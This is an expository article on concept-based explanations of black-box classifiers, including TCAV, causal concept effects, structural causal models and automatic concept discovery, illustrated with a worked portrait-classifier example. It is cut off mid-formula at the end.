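# Concept-based explanations of black-box classifiers: finding the concepts, estimating their causal effects and building the causal graph

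## What a concept-based explanation claims, and the three choices behind it

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, a chest X-ray or a product review, and returns a label or a score for each possible label. Most classifiers of images and text are deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of arithmetic and get their numerical settings from training on labelled examples. The numbers that the inner layers compute for a given input are the network's activations. Explainable AI is the field that studies why a classifier gave a particular output, which is much harder to find out than how often the classifier is right. A concept-based explanation accounts for the output in terms a person would use, such as "gray hair" or "fluid in the lung".

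### From pixels to concepts

Attribution, the more common kind of explanation, gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Grad-CAM turns the network's gradients (how fast the output changes as an inner value changes) into a heat map over the image. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, and SHAP divides the classifier's score among the input's features with a rule from game theory. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), lists reasons to distrust attribution. Randomising the network's parameters leaves some gradient-based explanations unchanged, and simple changes to the data can alter the importance scores without altering the prediction. Better methods might fix these problems, but they would still explain the output in terms of pixels.

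Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, show what is wrong with explaining a prediction by highlighting parts of the input. They trained one network to sort birds into nine groups and another to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, then ran LIME and SHAP on both. These methods highlighted roughly the bird and large parts of the lung. But wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the wing doesn't show which of them the network used. Similarly, effusion (a build-up of fluid) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) can affect the same region of the chest. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, ran Grad-CAM on a classifier that judges whether a face is young. The heat maps marked one man's chin and the area around one woman's eyes,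 but the man's map doesn't show whether the skin, the stubble or the lighting mattered. Highlighted words can be ambiguous too, since "cold" in a restaurant review may refer to the soup or to the waiter.

Sani and colleagues follow the philosopher James Woodward, for whom one thing helps explain another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Correlation alone is not enough, because it is symmetric and explanation is not. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Pixel methods do not always rely on correlation alone. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) points out that for a single image the pixels fully determine the output, and anyone can change a pixel and see what happens. Concepts are far fewer and people care about them, but they are harder to change.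 Turning a male doctor in a photograph into a female doctor with the same clothes and posture means producing a new photograph.

What counts as a concept is less settled than the name suggests. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) concedes that a precise definition is "not easy" and lists three properties to aim for instead: each example of the concept should mean something on its own, the examples should resemble one another and differ from those of other concepts, and the concept's presence should be necessary for the correct prediction of the class. The last of these is really a property of the classifier's behaviour, and a causal one. Poeta and colleagues sort the literature's concepts into four types:

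- attributes that people define in advance, such as "has a beak"
- clusters of similar samples that the network has learned to group
- prototypes, which are training examples or parts of them
- phrases from a written description of the class

Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, by default count anything that natural language can describe as a concept, including "fluffy ear". A workable shared definition is that a concept is a property of an input that a person can name or recognise, used as the unit of explanation. The definition includes "recognise" because a person can recognise a cluster of green birds before anyone has named it.

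Even when people agree on what the concept is, a sentence like "gray hair matters for the 'looks old' score" is ambiguous. It can mean that the score tends to be high in pictures with gray hair, that giving a person gray hair would raise the score, or that the network computes something corresponding to gray hair on the way to its output. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and much of the disagreement between methods comes from mistaking an answer about one for an answer about another.

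### Two meanings of "black box"

Explanations of this kind are usually for "black-box" classifiers, a term with two meanings that determine what an investigator can do. In the first, the investigator can read every activation and compute every gradient but does not know what the numbers mean. The methods that Lee and colleagues review assume this kind of access, since they match concepts to units, directions or regions among the activations. In the second, the investigator has query-only access and can only submit inputs of her choice and see the outputs. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) presents a method meant for any type of black-box classifier, which trains a second model to imitate the classifier's predictions from concepts.

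Authors do not always distinguish the two. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes TCAV as model-agnostic. TCAV scores concepts that the user names, but the score depends on gradients at an inner layer, so someone who can only query the model cannot compute it.

Some investigators cannot even choose the classifier's inputs. The procedure of Sani and colleagues works from a fixed table that lists, for each image, the concepts annotators marked in it and the classifier's prediction. They suggest it for auditing proprietary models, though it depends on someone having annotated the images. Being able to choose the inputs is still useful because it permits experiments. Sani and colleagues recount a case in which users found that Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun", while a similar picture with a light-skinned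 hand got "electronic device". When someone crudely recoloured the dark skin in the first picture to beige, the label changed to "monocular". This was an intervention made without seeing inside the network, but one rough edit to one picture is too little to estimate an average effect. Google apologised and revised the system but denied that there was evidence of systemic bias.

### The three choices

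Anyone building a concept-based explanation must decide who or what supplies the concepts, whether to estimate causal effects, and where the causal graph comes from. A user can specify the concepts in advance, typically with labelled examples, or an algorithm can search for them. Lee and colleagues call these approaches supervised and unsupervised, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) documents vulnerabilities in both. Specifying the concepts gives the user control over the vocabulary but limits the explanation to what the user thought to ask about, whereas a search can find unexpected concepts that a person must then interpret. A causal effect is the change in the output when a concept takes a different value and everything upstream of the concept stays the same. A method that doesn't estimate causal effects can report only that the concept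 and the output occur together. The causal graph is a diagram with arrows from direct causes to their effects. The builder can draw it from domain knowledge, learn it from data, or leave it out. These decisions are partly independent. For example, a builder can do well at discovering concepts but badly at discovering the relations among them, and Karimi (2026), in *Position*, treats these as separate tasks.

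### One example for the causal vocabulary

Suppose a collection of portraits in which half the people are old. Write O = 1 for old, G = 1 for gray hair and W = 1 for wrinkles. Age affects both hair and skin, and the two have no other connection. A classifier gives each portrait a score for "looks old":

```
P(O=1) = 0.5
P(G=1 | O=1) = 0.8      P(G=1 | O=0) = 0.2
P(W=1 | O=1) = 0.9      P(W=1 | O=0) = 0.1
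score = 0.1 + 0.6*G + 0.2*W
```

O is the person's real age group, and the score is the classifier's prediction. Bjøru and colleagues distinguish the two because the classifier can be wrong, and because a person's age affects the photograph, which in turn affects the score.

The simplest approach is to compare the mean scores of portraits with and without gray hair. Gray-haired people are old in 80% of cases, so the share with wrinkles is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and their mean score is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.848. Only 20% of the others are old and 26% have wrinkles, so their mean score is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.152. The difference of 0.696 is an association, which describes how the score varies with gray hair in the collection as it stands.

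Now give everyone gray hair, with dye or an image editor, and then give everyone hair that is not gray. Nobody gets older or younger in the process, so half of them have wrinkles both times. The mean scores are 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.80 and 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.20. Their difference, 0.60, is the average causal effect of gray hair on the score. The act of setting the hair regardless of what normally causes it is an intervention, and the notation for it is do(G=1). Goyal and colleagues define the effect of a yes-or-no concept C on a classifier f in just this form, for an image I:

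```
effect of C = E[ f(I) | do(C=1) ] - E[ f(I) | do(C=0) ]
```

The association between gray hair and the score overstates the causal effect by 0.096. All of the excess comes from wrinkles, which raise the score by 0.2 and are 48 percentage points more common among gray-haired people (0.48 × 0.2 = 0.096). This distortion is called confounding, and it arises because age causes both gray hair and wrinkles. Comparing people of the same age removes it. Among old people, the mean score is 0.88 with gray hair and 0.28 without, and the difference is the causal effect, 0.60. The distortion is far larger for wrinkles, because they affect the score weakly but often occur with gray hair, which affects it strongly. Portraits with and without wrinkles differ by 0.488 in mean score, while the causal effect of wrinkles is 0.20.

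Real networks produce the same pattern. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in a dataset where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar did not change the prediction, so the effect of colour was zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0, the maximum. Bars on a plain background are about as favourable a case as one could construct, because the experimenters controlled how each image was made. Nobody has that control over photographs of streets, where cars and bicycles tend to appear together.

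The score formula has no term for being old (O), but age still affects the score through gray hair (G) and wrinkles (W). If people became old, the probability of gray hair would rise by 0.6, adding 0.36 to the average score, and the probability of wrinkles would rise by 0.8, adding 0.16. The total effect of being old is therefore 0.52. The direct effect is the effect that remains when G and W are held fixed, which is 0 here. Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables are in the graph. If the classifier also responded to posture and posture was not among the concepts, the effect of age through posture would count as direct.

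| Concept | Difference in mean score as observed | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray hair (G) | 0.696 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wrinkles (W) | 0.488 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Being old (O) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |

For age the observed difference and the total effect agree, because nothing in the example causes age and so nothing can confound it.

The formula with the do-operator does not specify whether the effect is total or direct. Goyal and colleagues assume that one can change a single concept and leave all the others as they are, which they note may fail when concepts exclude one another. Under that assumption, the effect of being old is 0. Bjøru and colleagues let a change in one concept affect the others along the arrows, so the effect would be 0.52 if the arrows are right. They report the difference between the two approaches for an attractiveness classifier trained on CelebA, a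 collection of more than 200,000 annotated celebrity portraits. Among young women without makeup who were classified as unattractive, adding makeup would change the classification with probability 0.410 if makeup is allowed to alter how the nose and eyebrows appear, and 0.353 if it is not. (These are probabilities of crossing a threshold, so they are not on the same scale as the table above.) Readers of a report cannot tell which of the two "the effect of makeup" means unless the report states it.

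### From averages to a single person

So far everything has been an average over the collection. A counterfactual concerns one case: given this person, this portrait and this score, what would the score have been if a concept had been different? A graph is not enough for that. It takes a structural causal model, or SCM, which has an equation for each variable, giving its value from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything left out, together with the probabilities of the noise. One SCM for the example uses three independent random numbers between 0 and 1:

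```
O = 1 if U_O < 0.5, otherwise 0
G = 1 if U_G < 0.2 + 0.6*O, otherwise 0
W = 1 if U_W < 0.1 + 0.8*O, otherwise 0
```

Suppose someone is old, gray and wrinkled, with a score of 0.9. Without the gray hair, the score would have been 0.3, because age and wrinkles would not change. Calculating the expected score if this person had been young takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. In abduction, we use the observations to narrow down the noise, which gives U_G below 0.8 and U_W below 0.9. In the action step, we set O to 0. In prediction, we calculate the score under that change. Gray hair now requires U_G below 0.2, which has probability 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, and wrinkles require U_W below 0.1, which has probability 1/9. The expected score is therefore 0.1 + 0.6/4 + 0.2/9, or about 0.272. It is higher than the 0.24 expected for a young person picked at random because we know that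 this person turned gray in old age.

The 0.272 depends on the equations, which the data do not determine. If the noise behind gray hair in youth is unrelated to the noise behind it in old age, and likewise for wrinkles, the answer becomes 0.24, although every frequency in the collection and every average effect stays the same. Across all the equations that fit the probabilities above, the answer can range from 0.10 to 0.272. It is 0.10 only if the people who would be gray when young are exactly the ones who would not be gray when old. That makes no biological sense, but excluding it requires knowledge of biology. Bjøru and colleagues accept that no amount of observational or experimental data reveals the exact form of a structural equation, and they compute an interval when domain knowledge cannot supply that form.

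(In much of explainable AI a "counterfactual explanation" is something else, namely an input similar to the original that gets a different output. Bjøru and colleagues call that kind contrastive to avoid confusion.)

Karimi argues that an explanation needs nearly all of this. He maps the field's questions onto observational, interventional and counterfactual queries, and offers theorems that the true SCM is both sufficient and necessary for accurate and complete answers to all of them. The necessity result is weaker than it sounds, because it follows almost directly from his definition of an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true SCM predicts, and his assumption that the questions together can tell any two different SCMs apart. He anticipates this objection and presents the result as an ideal to approximate, and he grants that correlations may suffice for someone who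 only wants to detect patterns or biases. That reading seems right. The figure 0.696 is a correct answer for someone who only wants to know which portraits tend to score high, but it is wrong as a forecast of what hair dye would do.

### World graph and model graph

The phrase "the causal graph of a classifier" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the SCM of the world or the SCM of the model. Karimi assigns "Why are most successful applicants male?" to the SCM of the world and questions about internal architecture to the SCM of the model. But his theorems refer to one true SCM, which can cover both kinds of question only if it contains both the world and the network. Most methods model only one of the two.

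A world graph describes how concepts arise and produce the input, from which the classifier computes its prediction (concepts → input → prediction). In the example, O has arrows to G and W, which have arrows to the portrait, which has an arrow to the score. Goyal and colleagues draw a graph of this kind. Bjøru and colleagues do too, and add unnamed factors for whatever the concepts do not cover, such as the background. The last arrow is easy to determine by running the classifier on a given image. It is harder to determine how age, hair and makeup influence each other and how together they produce an image. A world graph suits questions such as "would the classifier have judged this person differently if she had been younger?"

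A model graph describes how the classifier goes from the input to the concepts it detects, and from those to its prediction. *ConSim* (2025) gives a formal version that splits a network in two. The first part computes the activations at some layer and translates them into concept values. The second translates these values back into activations and computes the prediction from them. Such a graph is meant to show which detected concepts the classifier's computation relies on and how it combines them. In the example, the graph has arrows to the score from detected gray hair and detected wrinkles, and nothing in it corresponds to age.

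Whether the classifier "uses" age depends on the graph. Being old raises the score by 0.52 in the world graph, but age plays no part in the model graph. Both answers are correct. An auditor worried about discrimination against older people needs the first, while an engineer looking for a component to repair needs the second. The two graphs can give different effects even for gray hair. If the classifier detects gray hair in only 90% of the portraits that show it, and never where there is none, then real gray hair raises the score by 0.54 on average, while detected gray hair still raises it by 0.60.

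Some work falls between the two. Sani and colleagues write the prediction as approximately a function of high-level features, which are functions of the pixels, so their graph is formally a model graph. But the feature values in their experiments come from bird annotations and radiologists' reports. An arrow from "effusion" to the prediction therefore concerns effusion as a radiologist reported it, and whether the network has anything like a detector for effusion remains open. Sani and colleagues say they hope for such internal features and intend the graph as a coarse approximation.

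*SurroCBM* (2023) finds concepts automatically and then fits a mapping from the concept values to the black box's outputs. One of its requirements is fidelity, meaning how closely the mapping matches those outputs. Such a mapping is a surrogate model, a more readable model that imitates the classifier but may compute the output from the concepts differently. For example, a second network could first compute 0.6G + 0.2W as an internal "age signal" and then add 0.1. Its outputs would be identical to the original network's on every portrait, but its model graph would have an extra node. An investigator who can only query the classifier cannot tell these two networks apart, so any model graph she draws describes her surrogate.

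## Explaining with concepts the user names

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which can explain a classifier using any concept the user can illustrate with examples. The method requires access to the network's activations. If the network distinguishes striped things from other things, its activations for striped pictures should differ systematically from the rest. TCAV finds that difference and then checks whether the class score depends on it. Much of the later work on concepts extends or criticises this method.

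### How TCAV arrives at a score

Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score. She collects pictures of striped things, which need not come from the network's training data, and a second set of random pictures. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one inner layer of her choice. If the layer computes m numbers, each picture becomes a point in m-dimensional space. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets, which means finding a flat boundary with most of the striped points on one side. The vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector, or CAV.

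The next step is to calculate, for each zebra picture, how fast the zebra score would rise if the activations moved a tiny step along the CAV. Write f(x) for the activations of input x at the chosen layer, h for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class k, and v for the CAV scaled to length 1:

```
S(x) = limit, as e goes to 0, of [ h(f(x) + e*v) - h(f(x)) ] / e
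     = gradient of h at f(x), multiplied by v (dot product)

TCAV = (number of class-k inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k inputs)
```

A TCAV score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90% of the zebra pictures. A score near 0.5 indicates that the concept has no consistent influence, and a score near 0 indicates that it lowers the zebra score.

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random, so the score needs a significance test. Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, with a fresh batch of random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a test that compares the concept's scores with those of random concepts, which use random pictures as their examples. The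 second test seems safer because it doesn't assume that random directions score 0.5 on average in the layer being tested.

Kim and colleagues tested whether TCAV scores track what a network relies on. They wrote a caption, such as "cab", on each of a set of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. A network could learn to classify by the object, the caption or both, and its accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly how much it relied on the object. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the object, and the TCAV score for the object was high in each. For cucumbers, both the reliance on the object and its TCAV score rose as more of the captions were random.

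Saliency maps, a kind of pixel attribution, did badly in the same experiment. Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk used them to rate how important the object and the caption were to the network. Their ratings correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Yeh and colleagues later wrote that people almost always got the answer right from TCAV scores, but the original account describes showing participants only saliency maps. The experiment is decent evidence that TCAV can tell two very different concepts apart, but much weaker evidence about concepts that tend to occur together.

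### Why the score is not a causal effect

The portrait example from the previous section shows what goes wrong. Suppose the classifier has a layer with just two activations, equal to G (gray hair) and W (wrinkles), and computes 0.1 + 0.6G + 0.2W from them. The gradient is then (0.6, 0.2) for every portrait. The simplest way to get a concept direction is Difference of Means, which subtracts the average activations of the comparison pictures from those of the concept pictures. Portraits with gray hair average (1, 0.74) and portraits without it average (0, 0.26), so the direction is (1, 0.48). The derivative along it, before scaling to length 1, is

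```
0.6*1 + 0.2*0.48 = 0.696
```

This exactly equals the observed difference in mean score, which includes confounding, rather than the causal effect of 0.60. The direction for "gray hair" has a large "wrinkles" component because the two often appear together in the pictures that define it.

Now suppose the classifier ignores wrinkles and computes 0.1 + 0.6G. The direction for wrinkles is (0.48, 1), so the derivative along it is 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288 for every portrait. Because the derivative is always positive, wrinkles get a TCAV score of 1.0 although their causal effect is zero. Goyal and colleagues found the same combination in their experiment with coloured bars.

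A classifier trained to separate the two sets, such as logistic regression, could do better here. One activation represents only gray hair, so the classifier can separate the sets without giving wrinkles any weight. But real activations are noisy mixtures. When they represent gray hair imperfectly, wrinkles help predict it, so a good classifier will give wrinkles some weight.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this entanglement and produced it deliberately. They built Elements, a collection of synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes in which they control how concepts relate to classes. In one version, all colours, shapes and textures combine freely. In another, only triangles can be red. For the class "striped triangles", a network trained on the first version had high TCAV scores only for stripes and triangles. A network trained on the second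 version also had a high score for red, which isn't part of the class definition. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score for red is misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, whatever its colour. This result makes their conclusion likely but doesn't prove it, because a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle and still make no mistakes. Settling the question would require an intervention on colour.

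TCAV's other problem is that it counts the signs of the derivatives and ignores their sizes. With the original classifier, gray hair and wrinkles both score 1.0, although one has three times the effect of the other. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take size into account. Averaging the derivatives would do so, but as the 0.696 shows, it would not remove the confounding. The derivative also describes a tiny step in activation space, which may not correspond to any change in a real picture. Estimating the effect of changing the concept itself requires a different method, such as the Causal Concept Effect (CaCE) of Goyal and colleagues.

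### Choices that change the answer

Using TCAV to measure sensitivity, without making any causal claim, still requires several choices that can change the result.

The first is the layer. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could pick out colours in every layer but did better on objects and people in later ones, so a layer that suits one concept may work poorly for another. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable answer. In Elements, classifiers separated the shape concepts with more than 93% accuracy in every layer that Nicolson and colleagues tested. Yet for the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. In a standard image network, "striped" appeared to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer and no influence in earlier ones.

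Nicolson and colleagues also prove that two directions in different layers can have the same effect on the network only if the function between the layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats with a period exactly equal to the CAV. This is very unlikely, so scores from two layers measure sensitivity to somewhat different versions of the concept. The scores usually don't contradict each other outright. In Elements, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority about the direction of the influence in 23% of cases, and in the image network this happened in 14%. Testing several layers, as Nicolson and colleagues recommend, will reveal such a disagreement but not which layer to believe.

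The comparison set matters as much as the concept examples, because a CAV describes how the two differ. If the user compares brown hair with black hair instead of with random pictures, she gets what Kim and colleagues call a relative CAV, and the score then concerns brown as opposed to black. Nicolson and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and tried to find CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. With random skin images for comparison, the linear classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time, which is close to guessing. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%. For three non-medical artefacts (rulers, dark corners and dark borders), it reached 80–90%. An auditor could therefore trust this network's CAVs for the artefacts more than those for the dermatological features.

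Even with the type of comparison set fixed, the result depends on which random pictures are used. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, give the example of a user who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and they confirm this on images, tables and text, and on models that combine images with text. The variance of the derivative S(x) falls at the same rate, but in most of their experiments, which used 10 to 300 random examples per run, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant.

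Their explanation is the sign count. If the true derivative for some zebra picture is zero, the estimate falls just above or just below zero depending on the sample, and a better estimate only moves it closer to zero on either side. The vote remains a coin flip. These borderline pictures also tend to flip together, since they all depend on the same CAV. If 40% of the pictures are borderline and all flip at once, the score jumps by 0.4 between runs, however large N is. (An exact zero is an idealisation. For a derivative merely close to zero, the sign would settle eventually, but perhaps only with far more examples than anyone uses.)

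What to do about this is in dispute. Wenkmann and Garreau advise dividing the random pictures among many runs of modest size and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average falls with the number of runs. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object that this makes each CAV noisier. They would spend all the pictures on one good CAV and replace the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

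```
vote for input x = Φ(α * S(x))
```

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply. A derivative of zero now counts as half a vote, and a very large α gives back ordinary TCAV. Assuming the quantities involved are normally distributed, Schnoor and colleagues derive a value of α for which a single CAV gives the same average score as the many-run method with no more variance. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because averaging many runs is the better remedy for someone who keeps the sign count, while the gradual vote removes the reason to count signs.

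Schnoor and colleagues offer a second choice of α that makes each vote gradual, equal to the probability that the true derivative is positive. The score still does not measure effect size, because a tiny positive influence measured very precisely gets a vote near 1.

A CAV can also be stable without representing the concept it is labeled with. Wenkmann and Garreau find that Difference of Means gives the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computation, but in the portrait example this estimator reliably produces a mixture of gray hair and wrinkles.

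The t-test can make TCAV scores seem more reliable than they are. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.0045, and an average of 0.52 is highly significant. All 500 runs also share the same concept pictures, so the test cannot detect that those pictures were badly chosen. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) measured how often TCAV reports a texture as significant for "great white shark", a class with no apparent connection to it. In the worst case, this happened 100% of the time with the t-test. Comparing the scores with those of random directions reduced the rate to 80%, and a permutation test, which generally shuffles the labels of the examples, reduced it to 60%. RCAV, an alternative method proposed in the same paper, had a rate of 93% with the t-test and 13% with the permutation test, which suggests that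 the t-test causes many of the false positives.

It is less clear how many concept examples are enough, because Wenkmann and Garreau's theory keeps the concept examples fixed and increases only the number of random ones. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search to find that "arms" mattered more than other concepts for the class "dumbbell". The concept's position in the pictures can also matter. Nicolson and colleagues trained one CAV on stripes at the left of the image and another on stripes at the right, and the two gave different scores for a class that the network had to recognise by position. A user can train CAVs this way to test whether a concept's position matters, but the scores may mislead her if her examples all happen to show the concept in the same place.

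Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction in a layer's activations. For example, a layer might have one activation for "left shoe is red" and another for "right shoe is red". These two numbers determine whether exactly one shoe is red, but no straight line separates the pairs that have this concept from the pairs that don't. The linear classifier will do poorly, and the user may wrongly conclude that the network has no information about the concept. Concept Activation Regions, an extension of TCAV, replace the line with a curved boundary. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the computation they require grows with the square of the number of random examples, whereas for ordinary CAVs it grows linearly.

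### When the concept labels are confounded

So far the labels themselves have been correct. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, examine what happens when something unrelated to the class influences both the image and the person who labels it. They use bird photographs in which annotators marked 312 concepts, such as "has a green back". For 112 of the concepts, a network predicted the annotation better from the image than from the species, even though a bird's species should be a good guide to its features. Most of the concepts with the largest gap concerned unusual colours. In one photograph of a Pelagic cormorant, reflections and the colour of the scene had led an annotator to mark the back as definitely green, which annotators rarely did for that species.

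Their remedy is a world graph with an unobserved confounder u, such as lighting. Let y be the class, c the annotated concepts, d the part of the concepts that is free of confounding, and x the image:

```
d = f1(y) + noise
c = d + h(u)
x = f2(u, d) + f3(y) + noise
```

If u is independent of y, averaging the annotations within each class turns the influence of u into a constant, so E[c | y] = f1(y) + constant. The class label acts as an instrument, a variable related to the concepts but not to the confounder. The procedure replaces each bird's annotations with the average for its species, trains a network to predict these averages from the image, then trains a second network to predict the species from the predicted concepts. Together, the two networks form a concept bottleneck model, which passes all its information through concepts. For the cormorant, the corrected model gave "green back"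 a value of 0.11, close to the species average of 0.12, whereas the annotator had given it 1.0.

On synthetic data, where the true concepts were known, the uncorrected estimates stayed biased however much data there was, and the correction brought them closer to the truth. However, Bahadori and Heckerman had generated these data to fit their graph. On the bird images, the correction raised the share with the correct species among the model's top five guesses from 39.5% to 49.3%. This gain in accuracy is weak evidence for the explanation, because the corrected concepts come from the species labels and should predict them well.

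The independence assumption is also doubtful in this case. Cormorants live near water, so water in the background is related to the species, and averaging within the species will not remove it. Averaging also discards real variation, such as the difference between male and female plumage. The loss is greatest when there are few classes. With only "old" and "young", the average for gray hair is 0.8 or 0.2 and the average for wrinkles is 0.9 or 0.1. Each is then a perfect function of the other, so no method could determine which of them a classifier uses. Bahadori and Heckerman suggest using the corrected labels in TCAV as well, but they experimented with bottleneck models, and the corrected labels would have this problem with a yes-or-no classifier.

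### What naming the concepts buys and costs

The main benefit is that the user already understands the vocabulary and can test a specific suspicion. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2 had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at grade 1. She could suggest this correction because the explanation was in her own terms, although the score doesn't establish that the aneurysms caused the mistakes.

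The drawback is that someone has to find or annotate examples of each concept, although random pictures are easy to get. Broden, a collection that many TCAV studies draw on, has about 50 examples per concept on average, according to Wenkmann and Garreau. Thirty or fifty pictures of stripes are easy to collect, but finding fifty skin lesions with irregular streaks takes a dermatologist's time. Methods that need every concept marked in every image require far more labelling. For the bird collection, marking 312 concepts in 11,788 photographs takes about 3.7 million judgements.

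More labels do not help with a concept that nobody thought to list. The dermatology data came with 12 clinical concepts, and Nicolson and colleagues labelled the rulers, dark corners and dark borders themselves because an earlier study had treated them as possible confounders. Testing only the clinical concepts could not have shown whether the network relied on rulers. Yeh and colleagues point out that several listed concepts may each be mildly related to the prediction while the most important one is missing. They propose measuring completeness, which is how well the classifier's predictions can be recovered from the listed concepts alone. A low value indicates that something is missing, but the user still has to guess what it is.

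## Extracting concepts from the classifier's internal activations

A user who doesn't know which concept is missing from her list can have an algorithm search for it. Many concept discovery methods search the network's activations, because inputs with similar activations tend to look similar to people too. These methods therefore need access to the activations. The algorithm first cuts the inputs into parts, such as image patches or short runs of words, since a whole photograph contains many concepts. It then runs the parts through the network and either groups those with similar activations or factorises the activations into a few recurring components. Finally, it scores each group or component for its importance to the predictions and outputs a ranked list of collections of parts.

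### Clusters of image segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* introduced Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), which later methods build on or compete with. ACE starts from about 50 images of one class and divides each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that some segments hold whole objects and others hold parts or textures. It resizes every segment to the network's input size, fills the area around it with a uniform colour, and records the activations at one layer. It then uses k-means clustering to sort the segments into a fixed number of groups with similar activations. ACE discards segments that are far from the centre of their group, along with groups that don't recur across the class's images. The remaining groups serve as concept examples for TCAV, so users don't have to collect their own.

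On 100 ImageNet classes, ACE found concepts that few users would have thought to test. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images inspected contained a jersey. For "carousel", the lights mattered more than the seats. People also found the concepts coherent. In an odd-one-out test, about 30 participants picked out the image from a different concept 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts labelled by hand.

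Filling and resizing the segments can distort the result. A car wheel that took up a twentieth of the photograph fills the whole input after resizing, and a long thin segment gets stretched. The network also responds to the fill colour and the segment's outline, so two segments could be grouped together because of their shapes. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) add two objections in *CRAFT*. A segment can belong to only one group, even if it shows two concepts, and discarding segments may lose useful information, though ACE doesn't measure how much.

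### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, fill this gap with an exact definition of completeness. They represent each concept as a direction in the space of activations and calculate how far each part of an input points along it, setting small values to zero. These concept values are all that they keep of the input. A small extra network, g, converts the values back into activations, and the remaining layers of the original network turn those into a prediction. The completeness of the concepts is then

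```
completeness = (A_concepts - A_chance) / (A_network - A_chance)
```

where A_concepts is the accuracy of these predictions with the best possible g, A_network is the original network's accuracy, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. A value of 1 means that the concepts alone support predictions as accurate as the network's, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

A list of individually important concepts can still have low completeness. Suppose a network outputs 1 when an odd number of m independent concepts are present, and each concept is present with probability one half. Knowing all but one of them doesn't help predict the output, because the remaining concept is equally likely to make it 0 or 1. Completeness therefore stays at 0 until the list includes all m concepts, when it rises to 1. TCAV might miss all of these concepts, since each one raises the output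 for half of the inputs and lowers it for the other half.

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to discover concepts. Their algorithm adjusts the concept directions to increase completeness, while rewarding directions that have very similar patches near them and penalizing directions that resemble each other. They tested it on synthetic images with up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. Participants looked at the ten closest patches for each discovered concept and chose the shape that the patches had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes from the algorithm's concepts, compared with an average of 3.9 for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, 3.8 for k-means, and 3.0 for ACE. However, only eight people judged each method, and the researchers knew how many concepts there were to find, which nobody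 knows for a real network.

To rank the concepts, Yeh and colleagues divide the total completeness η among them with Shapley values, the rule that SHAP applies to input features. The importance of concept i in a list of m concepts, which they call its ConceptSHAP value, is

```
s_i = sum over all subsets S that leave out i of
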